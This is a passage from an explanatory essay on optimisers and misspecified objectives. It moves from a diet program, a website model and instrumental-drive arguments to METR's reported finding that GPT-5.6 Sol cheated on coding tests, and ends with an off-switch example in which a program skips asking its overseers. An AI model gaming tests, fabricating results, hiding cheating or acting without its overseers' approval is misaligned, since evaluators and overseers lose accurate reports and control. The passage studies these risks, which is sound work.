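These figures imply that prevention costs about £4,900 per QALY and existing treatment about £14,600. At £30,000 per QALY, the middle of the new range, £3 billion spent on new medicines would produce 100,000 QALYs. The same money would produce about 206,000 in existing treatment, so moving it to new medicines would lose about two QALYs for each one gained. The York estimates are uncertain because nobody can directly observe which patients lose when money goes elsewhere, but the shadow price would have to be about twice as high for the new medicines to break even.

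As well as maximising QALYs, the government wanted to avoid American tariffs and support the pharmaceutical industry, and NICE mentioned benefits to the life sciences and the wider economy in its announcement. A minister could reasonably think these aims are worth some loss of health. To defend the threshold on those grounds, he would have to say how many QALYs he would give up for them.

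## What does a machine optimiser do with the goal it is given?

Oregon's commissioners could see that their first list of treatments was wrong, because they cared about something their formula left out. A computer program that searches for the best-scoring plan uses only its objective and constraints, and these may not reveal that nobody would accept the plan it finds.

### Pumping at night

Suppose the council lets a program decide when to run the pumps at its water station. The objective is to minimise the electricity bill, and the constraint is that every house must have water at all hours. Pumping takes 1,000 units of electricity a day, which cost 30p each in the daytime and 10p at night. The program runs the pumps at night, which saves £200 a day compared with daytime pumping, but the noise wakes 300 people.

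The council might think £200 is worth some broken sleep, but the program would make the same choice for a far smaller saving. If night electricity were cheaper by only a hundredth of a penny per unit, it would wake 300 people to save 10p. Quiet appears in neither the objective nor the constraints, so the program gives it no weight and will accept any amount of noise to cut the bill, however slightly.

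Protein also had a price of zero in Stigler's diet, but its price would have become positive if the required allowance had been high enough. The price of quiet stays at zero even when the street has none left, because the optimiser was given no requirement for it.

The program pumps at night because electricity is cheaper then, and its goal doesn't include the residents' sleep. If electricity were cheaper by day, it would pump by day and the residents would sleep well, but only by coincidence. Something valuable that the goal leaves out is at risk only when using it up improves the program's score.

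Once the council has noticed the noise, it can put a price on the noise or forbid pumping between eleven and six, but it must still think of anything else it left out of the goal.

### Five hundred gallons of vinegar

In the early 1950s Dantzig moved to California to work for RAND, and his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to let a computer choose his meals. The diet had to meet the usual nutritional requirements with fewer than 1,500 calories a day. Dantzig thought the trouble with diets was hunger, so he made his objective the feeling of being full rather than saving money. As a proxy for fullness, he used the weight of each food excluding its water. He entered data on more than 500 foods and told his wife, Anne, that he would eat whatever the computer chose.

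| The computer's proposal | Why the model allowed it | What the Dantzigs did |
|---|---|---|
| 500 gallons of vinegar | The data listed vinegar as containing no water | Decided that vinegar wasn't a food |
| 200 bouillon cubes a day | Nothing limited salt | Allowed at most three cubes |
| Two pounds of bran a day | Nothing limited bran | Allowed a couple of cupfuls |
| Two pounds of blackstrap molasses a day | Nothing limited molasses | Gave up on the computer |

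The vinegar came from an error in the data, which made every pound of vinegar count as a pound of solid food. One wrong figure among 500 foods would hardly affect an average, but the simplex method searches for the diet with the highest score, so it will pick a food whose score is falsely high.

The bouillon cubes appeared because the requirements set no limit on salt. Dantzig mixed four of them in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why there was no limit, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. The nutritionists had written for readers who would limit their salt themselves.

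Dantzig's limit of three bouillon cubes only kept the computer from including too many cubes. Each limit ruled out one absurd diet without specifying what was wrong with it, so the computer chose the next food that scored well. It replaced bran with molasses because the two apparently had similar nutritional contents.

*An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (Kloumann and Tygert, 2020) suggests that setting boundaries can be more robust than optimising within them, unless too many people push against the boundaries. An optimiser pushes against every boundary that holds down its score. Dantzig's diet program chose 200 bouillon cubes a day when there was no limit, and with a limit of three it will normally use all three. Dantzig therefore had to set each limit at an amount he would be content to eat every day, which is less than the most he could stand.

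Anne had been studying the menus and thought they contained some good ideas. She put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds. The computer's suggestions were useful to her because she could judge a meal by standards nobody had written down.

### A website with four aims

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who can describe only part of what she wants. The world has L attributes, and she would like more of each. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point she can have more of one only by giving up some of another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't fall. The machine's objective rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. The machine changes the world gradually until the objective is as high as it can go.

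Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (a), the quality of engagement (b), the diversity of the content (c) and the well-being of the community (d). The total benefit is a + b + c + d. Users' attention and space on the screen are limited, which the model represents by requiring that

a² + b² + c² + d² ≤ 100

Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers tell the machine to maximise only a + b. Suppose the site starts with little revenue and engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being, and that none of the four can fall below zero. If the machine shifts attention evenly from the second pair to the first, the site passes through these stages:

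| Stage | a and b, each | c and d, each | Machine's score | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for the designers | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the machine does what the designers hoped, and the total rises from 16 to 20. The total then falls, while the machine's score keeps rising. In the final stage, the machine gains 0.14 points by using up the last two points of diversity and well-being. Designers who watched only the score would see no reason to stop at 10.

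Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the process settles, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed portion of the shared resource to raise an attribute in the objective. That would increase its score, so the process would not yet have settled.

This proof assumes that diversity and revenue draw on the same resources. If diversity used none of the attention that revenue depends on, cutting it would free no attention for revenue, and the machine would gain nothing by cutting it.

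The second theorem concerns how bad the outcome can get. Suppose a man has money in two bank accounts and cares only about the total. He tells a machine to maximise the balance of the first account, so it moves all the money out of the second into the first, then overdraws the second to move more. If overdrafts are free and unlimited, he is no poorer however large the overdraft grows. But if the bank keeps 10p of every pound overdrawn, he loses £100 for each £1,000 of overdraft, and his losses have no limit. If the bank caps the overdraft at £1,000, he can lose only £100.

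Unlimited loss is certain only if two conditions hold. First, for any level of benefit, the possible states that are at least that good must form a compact set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must be either impossible or worse than that level. Free overdrafts break this condition, because the man can move money forever and keep the same total. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The overdraft limit and the website's floor of zero both break this condition.

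When both conditions hold, leaving even one attribute out of the objective means that the total benefit eventually falls below any level the designer names, whichever attributes she included. If the first condition fails, there is at least one incomplete objective that a machine can push as far as possible while the benefit keeps returning to a tolerable level.

The theorem applies to a machine that optimises forever, which no real machine does. It doesn't show that a little optimisation is harmful, and the website gained from it at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. One is to forbid the machine to change any omitted attribute. Every gain in its score is then a real gain, but on this website the machine could do nothing, because all the attention is already in use. The designers would also need to know which attributes they had left out.

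The other remedy is to keep revising the objective. At each stage, the designers include the attributes that add most to the total per unit of attention. The box workshop made the same comparison between what its last pound added at the bench and on the machine. On the website, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to include at the start. When all four attributes reach 5, each adds the same and the designers should switch the optimiser off.

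This works only if the machine changes things slowly enough for people to react and doesn't waste resources. A wasteful machine could destroy a great deal of diversity for a trivial gain in revenue before anyone responded. The only safe response to the worst such machine is to switch it off at once.

The two remedies work better together. The designers could let the machine trade revenue against diversity, with the other two attributes held fixed, until each reaches 5. It could then do the same with engagement and well-being, which would bring the total to 20. But the designers must know at every stage how much each attribute matters, and they originally left two of them out because they were hard to measure.

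Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about much more capable machines. They consider any fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. They accept that most known cases of reward hacking, where a system scores highly in a way its designers didn't intend, have been harmless, and that designers can usually fix the objective. They think the danger comes from competence. A humanoid robot that moves its joints at random will fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world.

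They prove that, under their conditions, a designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information to make such an objective safe. Limiting the machine's abilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still gives valuable results, much like stopping the website at 20. Much of the conclusion depends on their assumption that optimising an arbitrary objective turns out far worse than acting at random, which is plausible for a machine that can rearrange the world.

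### Would a cleverer machine choose better ends?

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even a very intelligent machine need not realise that its objective is foolish. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (what earlier sections call an ultimate end). In his best-known example, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips.

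Bostrom's thesis resembles Robbins's view that efficiency is neutral between ends, but it is a claim about what kinds of mind could exist. Robbins's view follows from the meaning of "efficient", which is why Anna and Ben can both be efficient. Bostrom's thesis could be false even if Robbins was right. For example, anyone clever enough to plan well might inevitably come to care about other people. There would still be a least-cost plan for a cruel end, but no clever planner would want to carry it out.

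Some philosophers think an end can be irrational in itself. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except on Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. He makes no mistake about the facts or the costs, yet many people find his preference irrational. If they are right, a perfectly rational being couldn't have that preference.

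Bostrom can reply that by intelligence he means skill in predicting, planning and fitting means to ends. The man with the strange view of Tuesdays may have plenty of that skill. This reply protects the thesis but makes it more modest, because it shows at most that a brilliant planner could have a terrible goal, not how likely developers are to build one.

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently, protect themselves from harm and keep others from changing their goals. He also expected them to improve their own software, because a lasting improvement helps with everything they do later. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) uses the example of a chess robot. The robot needs computing power to choose its moves and could spend money on chess books and tutors, so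 its harmless goal gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

In the box workshop, an owner who wants boxes and an owner who wants trained people would disagree about what the workshop is for, but both could do more with a bigger budget. Whenever a shortage of some resource limits a score, more of that resource will raise it, whatever the score measures. So an optimiser can serve any end equally well and still have a predictable use for money.

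The argument is weaker when the end is limited. A machine that must make exactly ten boxes at least cost gets a worse score if it uses more wood than it needs. But that penalty restrains the machine only where resources have a price. If it can take electricity from a neighbour without a charge in its accounts, the least-cost plan may be to take as much as it can use.

LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions other exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. It also describes two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker one might destroy itself to leave the stronger in control. Acquiring resources can also be risky. A chess robot that tries to rob a bank may be switched off, and then it could no longer play chess. By Omohundro's argument, the robot has a reason to get money, but the strength of that reason depends on its chances of success.

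Heylighen (2026) objects in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that no machine could pursue such goals systematically. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers, far too many for any computer to compare. A paperclip machine that set out to remove every obstacle would have to consider hurricanes, termites, rust, sunspots and endless other things. Replacing wood with metal would stop the termites but encourage rust.

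This objection is good against a machine that finds the best of all possible plans, but less convincing against one that finds a good plan. People make money without listing everything that could go wrong, and chess programs beat the best human players without examining every possible game.

### Eleven hours or two hundred and seventy

For years, developers have seen systems raise their scores without doing the intended task. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by going in circles to collect points, never finishing the race. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues told language models to win against a chess program. After inferring that their opponent was too strong to beat legally, models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often exploited flaws in the test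 software to record a win.

By 2026 this behaviour could make a model's abilities hard to measure. In June of that year, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test, which had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR uses the results to estimate a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

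METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored the cheating runs.

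| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three properly, cheats on four and fails the other three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds in three cases out of ten, so tasks of this length are beyond its time horizon. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds in seven out of ten, and the tasks are well within its horizon. If the four runs in which it cheated are left out, it succeeds in three out of six, and the tasks are exactly at its time horizon.

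The three rules also fit different ends. Someone who wants working software will count cheating as failure, while someone who wants to know whether the model can get past a test by any means will count it as success. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so that rule isn't neutral either. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

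METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result. OpenAI also acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its own report on the model, as quoted by R&D World.

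METR's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol show that a capable language model will sometimes earn a high score by means its testers have ruled out. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the findings don't show how often GPT-5.6 Sol would cheat in ordinary work.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, and took this as a sign that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous behaviour. If future models cheat much less, METR may worry more, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. Detected cheating is only a proxy for cheating, and training a model to reduce detected cheating could make it better at hiding it. METR therefore welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

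### What the model learned

OpenAI probably did not use METR's score as its training objective. A model that cheats on METR's tasks would then have learned to do so elsewhere, so the scoring rules for those tasks can't explain its behaviour on their own.

Maier and colleagues think people too readily assume that a trained model satisfies the objective its developers specified. They call this the Objective Satisfaction Assumption and divide the difference between the trained model and the best possible one into three parts:

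shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because a model of limited size can't represent every possible way of responding. Estimation error arises because developers train it on a limited set of examples. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it has found the best settings for those examples. (Maier and colleagues treat all three as at least zero. In fact, stopping early sometimes produces a model that does better on new cases, which makes the third part negative, but the total can't be.)

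The limited examples matter most here, because they can change what the model learns to do. Suppose developers want a model to recognise insects, and nearly all their insect photographs also show leaves. The model may learn to look for leaves. It would then do well on similar photographs but fail to recognise a beetle in a kitchen. The developers' stated objective was correct, but recognising leaves scored almost as well as recognising insects on their examples.

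Maier and colleagues add that the stated objective is only a proxy for what the developers want. They then use mathematical work on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, to ask what happens when developers select harder and harder for a high score. The outcome depends on how often very large errors in the score occur, compared with very large differences in real quality.

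Suppose there are 1,000 candidate programs whose real quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10. A test gives 990 of them the correct score. The other ten, which are of average quality, exploit a flaw in the test and score 50 points too high. If a developer keeps the 500 programs with the highest scores, their average quality is about 7.5. If she keeps the top 50, it is about 8.8. But if she keeps only the top ten, she gets the ten that exploit the flaw, and their average quality is 5, the same as if she had chosen at random. If programs that exploit the flaw tended to be worse than average, choosing the top ten would be worse than choosing at random.

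Maier and colleagues consider it plausible that strong optimisation of general-purpose AI will become harmful by default. They want to limit how far developers optimise such systems, because nobody can tell in advance when the harm will begin. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that harm is likely. The mathematical results cover particular kinds of distribution, and further selection still helps if large errors are rarer than large differences in quality.

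The gap between objective and behaviour also makes Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem a weaker reason to expect disaster. The theorem is about a machine that pushes a fixed objective as far as it will go. A trained model that only roughly follows its objective may leave alone many of the goods the objective omits. But then its developers can't tell what it will do by checking the objective, because it may have learned to look for something else, such as leaves.

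### Reading between the lines

Dantzig's computer had no data showing that people don't drink vinegar by the gallon, but a modern language model is trained on many recipes. Heylighen argues that this kind of training makes the old warnings about paperclips largely irrelevant. A language model learns to continue human texts in plausible ways, and the values of the people who wrote those texts affect which continuations are plausible. If someone asks for a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, the model will suggest machines and materials, but it won't suggest human flesh as a raw material, even though the request doesn't rule it out. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to such models, because they learn knowledge and values together.

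The omitted goods now have, in effect, a price above zero, because the model has learned from its texts roughly how much people care about them. This seems right for many ordinary requests. A council that asks a language model for a pumping schedule may well get a warning about noise. But Heylighen goes too far when he writes that the texts are highly unlikely to include plans for murder or theft. Novels, news reports and court records contain many such plans, and a model can learn to continue these texts as well as harmless ones.

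In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2022) argues that language is necessary for reliably aligning a machine's values with people's. He compares the designer and the machine to any pair in which one party acts for another, such as a customer who orders groceries online and the grocer who picks them. Such arrangements go wrong largely because one side knows things the other doesn't, and language is an unusually powerful way to share information.

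If he is right, language models have overcome an obstacle that Dantzig's computer could not. But LaCroix claims only that language is necessary, and his example of a grocer shows why it may not be enough. The customer wants fresh food, while the grocer wants to get rid of whatever is close to its date. The grocer understands what "fresh" means and may still send the old lettuce. Similarly, the task had disallowed some of the strategies that METR counts as cheating. A model that uses those strategies may have understood the instructions, so explaining the task more fully wouldn't necessarily stop it.

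The way developers train these models helps explain why a model can understand what people want and still do something else. Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives that score a machine's actions directly, as when it learns to imitate people, from objectives that score only the outcome. Heylighen's account fits the first kind, which developers use when they train language models on human texts. But developers then train the models further with other objectives, often using a reward that is a proxy for what people prefer. If a coding model is rewarded whenever the tests pass, a trick that makes them pass can receive as much reward as a working program.

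Heylighen agrees that forcing a language model to maximise a single quantity would encourage reward hacking. He and the people he criticises therefore disagree mainly about how closely real models resemble such a maximiser. METR's findings suggest that the resemblance is partial. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often, but even when METR counted every detected case as a failure, it estimated that the model could complete about half of the tasks that take people 11 hours.

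A language model can also write an ordinary optimiser. If the council asks the model to cut its electricity bill, the model may write a short program that finds the cheapest hours for pumping. Even if the model has learned that people need sleep, the program will run the pumps at night unless the model or someone at the council includes the noise in the calculation.

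## Can ends be inferred from the means that someone chooses?

The residents beside the council's pumps shut their windows at night, pay more for houses on quiet streets and complain about late parties. A machine could infer from this behaviour that they want to sleep, even if nobody at the council wrote this down. Economists have tried to infer people's wants from their purchases since the 1930s, and computer scientists now try to do the same with all kinds of behaviour.

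### Apples and pears

The basic idea of revealed preference is that someone who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another likes the first at least as much. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the method to the American economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed a first version in 1938.

Suppose a shopper spends £10 a week on apples and pears. In the second week, the two prices swap, and so do the quantities she buys.

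| | Cost of 2 apples and 4 pears | Cost of 4 apples and 2 pears |
|---|---|---|
| First week (apples £1, pears £2) | £10 (she buys this) | £8 |
| Second week (apples £2, pears £1) | £8 | £10 (she buys this) |

In the first week she could have bought the other bundle and another £2 of fruit. If she always likes to have more, she must prefer the bundle with four pears. By the same reasoning, the second week shows that she prefers the bundle with four apples, so no single ranking fits both purchases.

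Conflicts can also run through a longer chain, as when someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference rules out conflicts in chains of any length. Under this axiom, if a chain of purchases shows that A is at least as good as B, then A must have cost at least as much as B when the shopper bought B.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases satisfies this axiom if and only if some utility function fits it. A utility function gives each bundle a number, with higher numbers for better bundles, and it fits the record if every purchase was the best the shopper could afford. Someone who follows one ranking naturally avoids conflicts. Afriat showed that, conversely, anyone who avoids conflicts buys as if she were following one ranking.

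Usually many rankings fit the same purchases. Suppose the shopper had bought 4 apples and 3 pears in the first week, and 3 apples and 4 pears in the second. Each bundle cost £10 when she bought it, and the other would have cost £11. Her purchases don't conflict, but they don't show which bundle she prefers, because in each week she couldn't afford the other one.

### A score for consistency

Most real records contain some conflict, so Afriat also devised the critical cost efficiency index to measure how serious it is. The analyst scales down the shopper's budget by a factor e, between 0 and 1, so that each purchase counts as evidence only against bundles that cost no more than e times what she spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the conflicts disappear.

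At e = 0.9, each of the shopper's £10 purchases counts as showing that she likes what she bought at least as much as any bundle costing up to £9. The rejected bundle cost £8 each time, so the conflict remains. At e = 0.8, the limit equals the rejected bundle's cost, so neither purchase shows a strict preference and she could like the two bundles equally. Her index is therefore 0.8.

In *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, Polisson and Quah (2024) explain the index as a measure of overspending. Whatever consistent ranking we give the shopper, in at least one week she could have done as well by that ranking for about a fifth less money. If she likes the two bundles equally, she wasted £2 each week. This resembles the score for the box workshop, except that an analyst can count boxes but can't observe how well off the shopper meant to be.

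A score of 1 shows that choices are consistent, but it doesn't show that the ends are worth pursuing. A man who spends his whole budget on gin at any price scores 1, and so does a woman who spends hers on milk. (A score of 1 can also hide a conflict. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that this can happen when a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one.)

A score below 1 doesn't prove waste either. The shopper may have had a guest who loved pears the first week and one who loved apples the second, in which case she bought well both times. An analyst who reads 0.8 as inefficiency has to assume that her ends stayed the same, which is a bigger assumption if wants change as people act on them.

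### Dutch households and language models

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used the index to compare the quality of people's decisions. They recruited 1,182 adults from an online panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, at prices that changed each time. Only one account, drawn at random, would pay out.

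People with higher incomes and more education scored higher for consistency, as did younger people. Among households with similar income, education and other basic characteristics, a score one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19 per cent more wealth. This association doesn't prove that consistency made anyone richer, though it changed little when the researchers allowed for several other explanations.

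As Choi and colleagues say, the test "makes no assumptions about what is reasonable to maximize". Someone who always puts everything into the cheaper account, and so risks getting nothing, can score 1, as can someone who always arranges to get the same amount from either account. The link with wealth makes the index look like a measure of good decisions, but only because most people want wealth, unlike, say, a monk who consistently gave his money away.

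Language models do well on such tests. Chen and colleagues found in an early study, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), that GPT-3.5 averaged over 0.997 on choices about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), gave each of four later models 100 rounds of 25 choices.

| | Average index, choices about risk | Average index, sharing with another person |
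|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| People, averages in earlier experiments | 0.881 to 0.980 | 0.860 to 0.967 |

These models are now old, and the tests were easy because they involved only two goods. People do worse on harder tests. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, analysed an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three goods. Only 20 of them satisfied the axiom exactly, and the average index was 0.870. Even so, training a forecasting model on invented, perfectly consistent shoppers reduced its errors in predicting these people's choices by at least 17 per cent. A single consistent ranking can therefore be a useful approximation even for people whose choices don't fit one exactly.

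Wang and colleagues also told the models to answer as people of various ages, educations and occupations. This hardly changed the consistency scores, but in a separate set of games the assigned occupations changed what the models chose. If both findings hold generally, a line in the prompt can give a model different ends without making it less consistent. However, Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which specialist roles made choices much less consistent.

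Andrews proposes using the index to train models as well as to test them, by penalising a model for how far its score falls below 1. He stresses that the penalty can't replace other training, since a perfectly consistent model could have terrible aims. The survey of reinforcement learning also warns that results vary with the prompt, the model and the subject, and advises against treating them as evidence that a model has a stable utility function.

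*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gives a reason for this caution. It fitted rankings to the choices that seven models made between pairs of outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. The rankings correctly predicted about 94 per cent of the choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting. But the paper's subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap", and its title suggests that what a model consistently prefers on a questionnaire may not motivate what it does.

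Models are also unreliable when they estimate other people's preferences. If a woman would pay £30 for a lamp and £20 for a clock, she should be willing to pay £10 to swap the clock for the lamp. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers to such questions were consistent with each other, and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them.

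### What a diagnosis reveals

Choices depend on beliefs as well as ends. Suppose a model has to say whether a patient has a disease, and it says yes. If it thinks the chance is 50 per cent, its answer implies that missing a case is at least as bad as a false alarm. If it thinks the chance is only 20 per cent, it must treat a missed case as at least four times as bad, because

0.2 × cost of a missed case ≥ 0.8 × cost of a false alarm

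The same "yes" therefore fits different ends, depending on what the model believes.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, dealt with this by asking models separately for the probability of disease. They then looked for the costs that best explained the models' decisions, including any decisions to defer. They did this for four medical problems and four models, including two versions of GPT-5. The fitted costs accounted for 61 to 82 per cent of decisions, depending on the model. The costs that the models stated when asked accounted for only 24 to 60 per cent.

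The inferred costs also depended on the prompt. When the prompt gave only the patient's details, some models deferred almost every time, as if deferring had no cost. When it also stated a probability, they made more diagnoses, which implied a higher cost of deferring, even if the probability was the model's own earlier estimate. Anyone inferring how much weight these models give to a missed case would therefore have to say which prompt reveals the actual weight.

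### The reward that fits everything

In reinforcement learning, a machine receives a numerical reward for what happens and learns to maximise the total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. A car maker might record good drivers and try to infer how they weigh speed against comfort and safety, a trade-off that engineers could not easily write down.

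Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). A reward explains a driver's behaviour if, in every situation, what he does leads to at least as much total reward as anything else he could do:

total reward after his action ≥ total reward after any other action

They observed that a reward of zero for everything always satisfies this condition, because it makes both sides zero. A driver who cares about nothing has no reason to change how he drives. A reward of 7 at every moment would fit equally well if the length of the drive were fixed.

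Afriat avoided this difficulty by assuming that shoppers are never completely satisfied, so some slightly different bundle would always be better. Without that assumption, the shopper's purchases of apples and pears wouldn't conflict, since she might not care what she eats.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing, among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour, one under which departing from that behaviour loses as much reward as possible, while favouring small and simple rewards. This rules out the zero reward. But it is a rule of thumb that the researchers brought to the data, and it would make a driver who only slightly prefers his usual route seem to prefer it strongly.

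### The long way home

All these methods assume that people are fairly good at getting what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked what happens without that assumption.

Suppose a man can drive home by the motorway in 20 minutes or by the coast road in 50, and he always takes the coast road. At least three explanations fit his choice.

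| What he wants | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| A long drive | Takes the best route for his end | Coast road |
| A short drive | Takes the worst route for his end | Coast road |
| Nothing in particular | Takes the coast road whatever he wants | Coast road |

More observations of the same kind won't separate the first two explanations, because the best route by one standard is always the worst by the opposite standard. If the council opens a third road that takes 70 minutes, a man who wants a long drive and chooses well will take it, and so will a man who wants a short drive and chooses as badly as possible.

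Armstrong and Mindermann write this as p(R) = π. R is the reward, or what the person wants, p is a "planner" that turns wants into actions, and π is the resulting behaviour. An observer sees only π and must infer both p and R from it, which is like trying to identify two numbers from their product. If the product is 12, it stays 12 when both numbers change sign. Similarly, the man would still take the coast road if both his ends and his skill were reversed. For any end, there is a planner that would produce exactly the observed behaviour.

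Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest of the theories that fit equally well, doesn't help here. "He wants a long drive and chooses well" is about as short as its opposite, "he wants a short drive and chooses badly". The truth may also be more complicated than either. Perhaps the man wants to get home soon, but overestimates the traffic on the motorway and is nervous at its junctions. That takes longer to write down than "he wants to drive along the coast", so a preference for short explanations would favour the wrong one.

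The simplest theories of a person's ends tend to imply that everything he does is exactly what he wanted. A similar problem arose when the council described its end as safe water "by the longer route", which made the longer pipeline efficient by definition.

An observer who knows the end can use the least-cost criterion to judge whether a plan is efficient. To infer the end from the plan, the observer must assume something about how efficient the plan is. One could try to measure a man's skill first, by offering him £20 to get home quickly and seeing which road he takes. But this assumes he wants the £20, and to use the result elsewhere one must also assume he chooses equally well when nobody is paying him.

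He could tell people that he likes the sea. Most of us would believe him, because we assume that people usually know what they want and say so. But speaking is also one of his actions, so it is part of π, and a man who always defeated his own ends would also mislead us about what they are.

Nobody seriously thinks that drivers always pick the worst road. People share a rough idea of the mistakes that people make, so they understand each other's aims well enough to live together. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer needs some such idea and can't get it from behaviour alone, but they don't show that all such ideas are equally good.

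The choice of assumptions matters most where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Suppose two officials read the same bank statements, which show that a man of 30 saves nothing for retirement. One assumes that he plans well, concludes that he cares little about his old age, and leaves him alone. The other assumes that he puts things off, concludes that he wants a pension, and enrols him in one.

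### A machine that asks first

Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed that a machine should treat its inferences about people's ends as uncertain. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), they and two colleagues describe a game in which a person and a robot both do well only if the person gets what she wants, but only she knows what that is. The robot therefore has a reason to watch her and learn, and she has a reason to teach it.

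In an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), Harriet can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 52 cents to Harriet and a staple 48. Her own two paperclips would be worth $1.04, more than the $1.00 for one of each. But if she makes two paperclips, the robot will make 90 more, for a total of $47.84. If she makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, for a total of $51, so she makes one of each.

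A robot that thought she was just making the most valuable pair would conclude that paperclips and staples were worth exactly the same to her. If the robot knows she is teaching it, it can infer only that a paperclip is worth between about 45 and 55 cents. That inference is correct because it rests on the right assumption about how she chooses.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the same four researchers, shows why a machine that is unsure of its objective may let people stop it. Suppose the council's pumping program estimates a 70 per cent chance that pumping at night is worth £200 to the council, and a 30 per cent chance that it does £300 of harm because of the noise. Daytime pumping counts as zero.

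- If the program goes ahead, the expected gain is 0.7 × £200 − 0.3 × £300, or £50.
- If it asks, and the council always knows what it wants, the expected gain is 0.7 × £200, or £140.

Asking is worth an extra £90, so the program should ask if doing so costs less than that.

Now suppose the council gives the wrong answer with probability q. The expected gain from asking falls to £140 − £230q, which is less than £50 once q exceeds about 0.39. If the program estimates that q is higher than this, its expected gain is greater if it pumps without asking. How much it defers therefore depends on its estimate of the council's competence, and it can't get that estimate from the council's behaviour without further assumptions.

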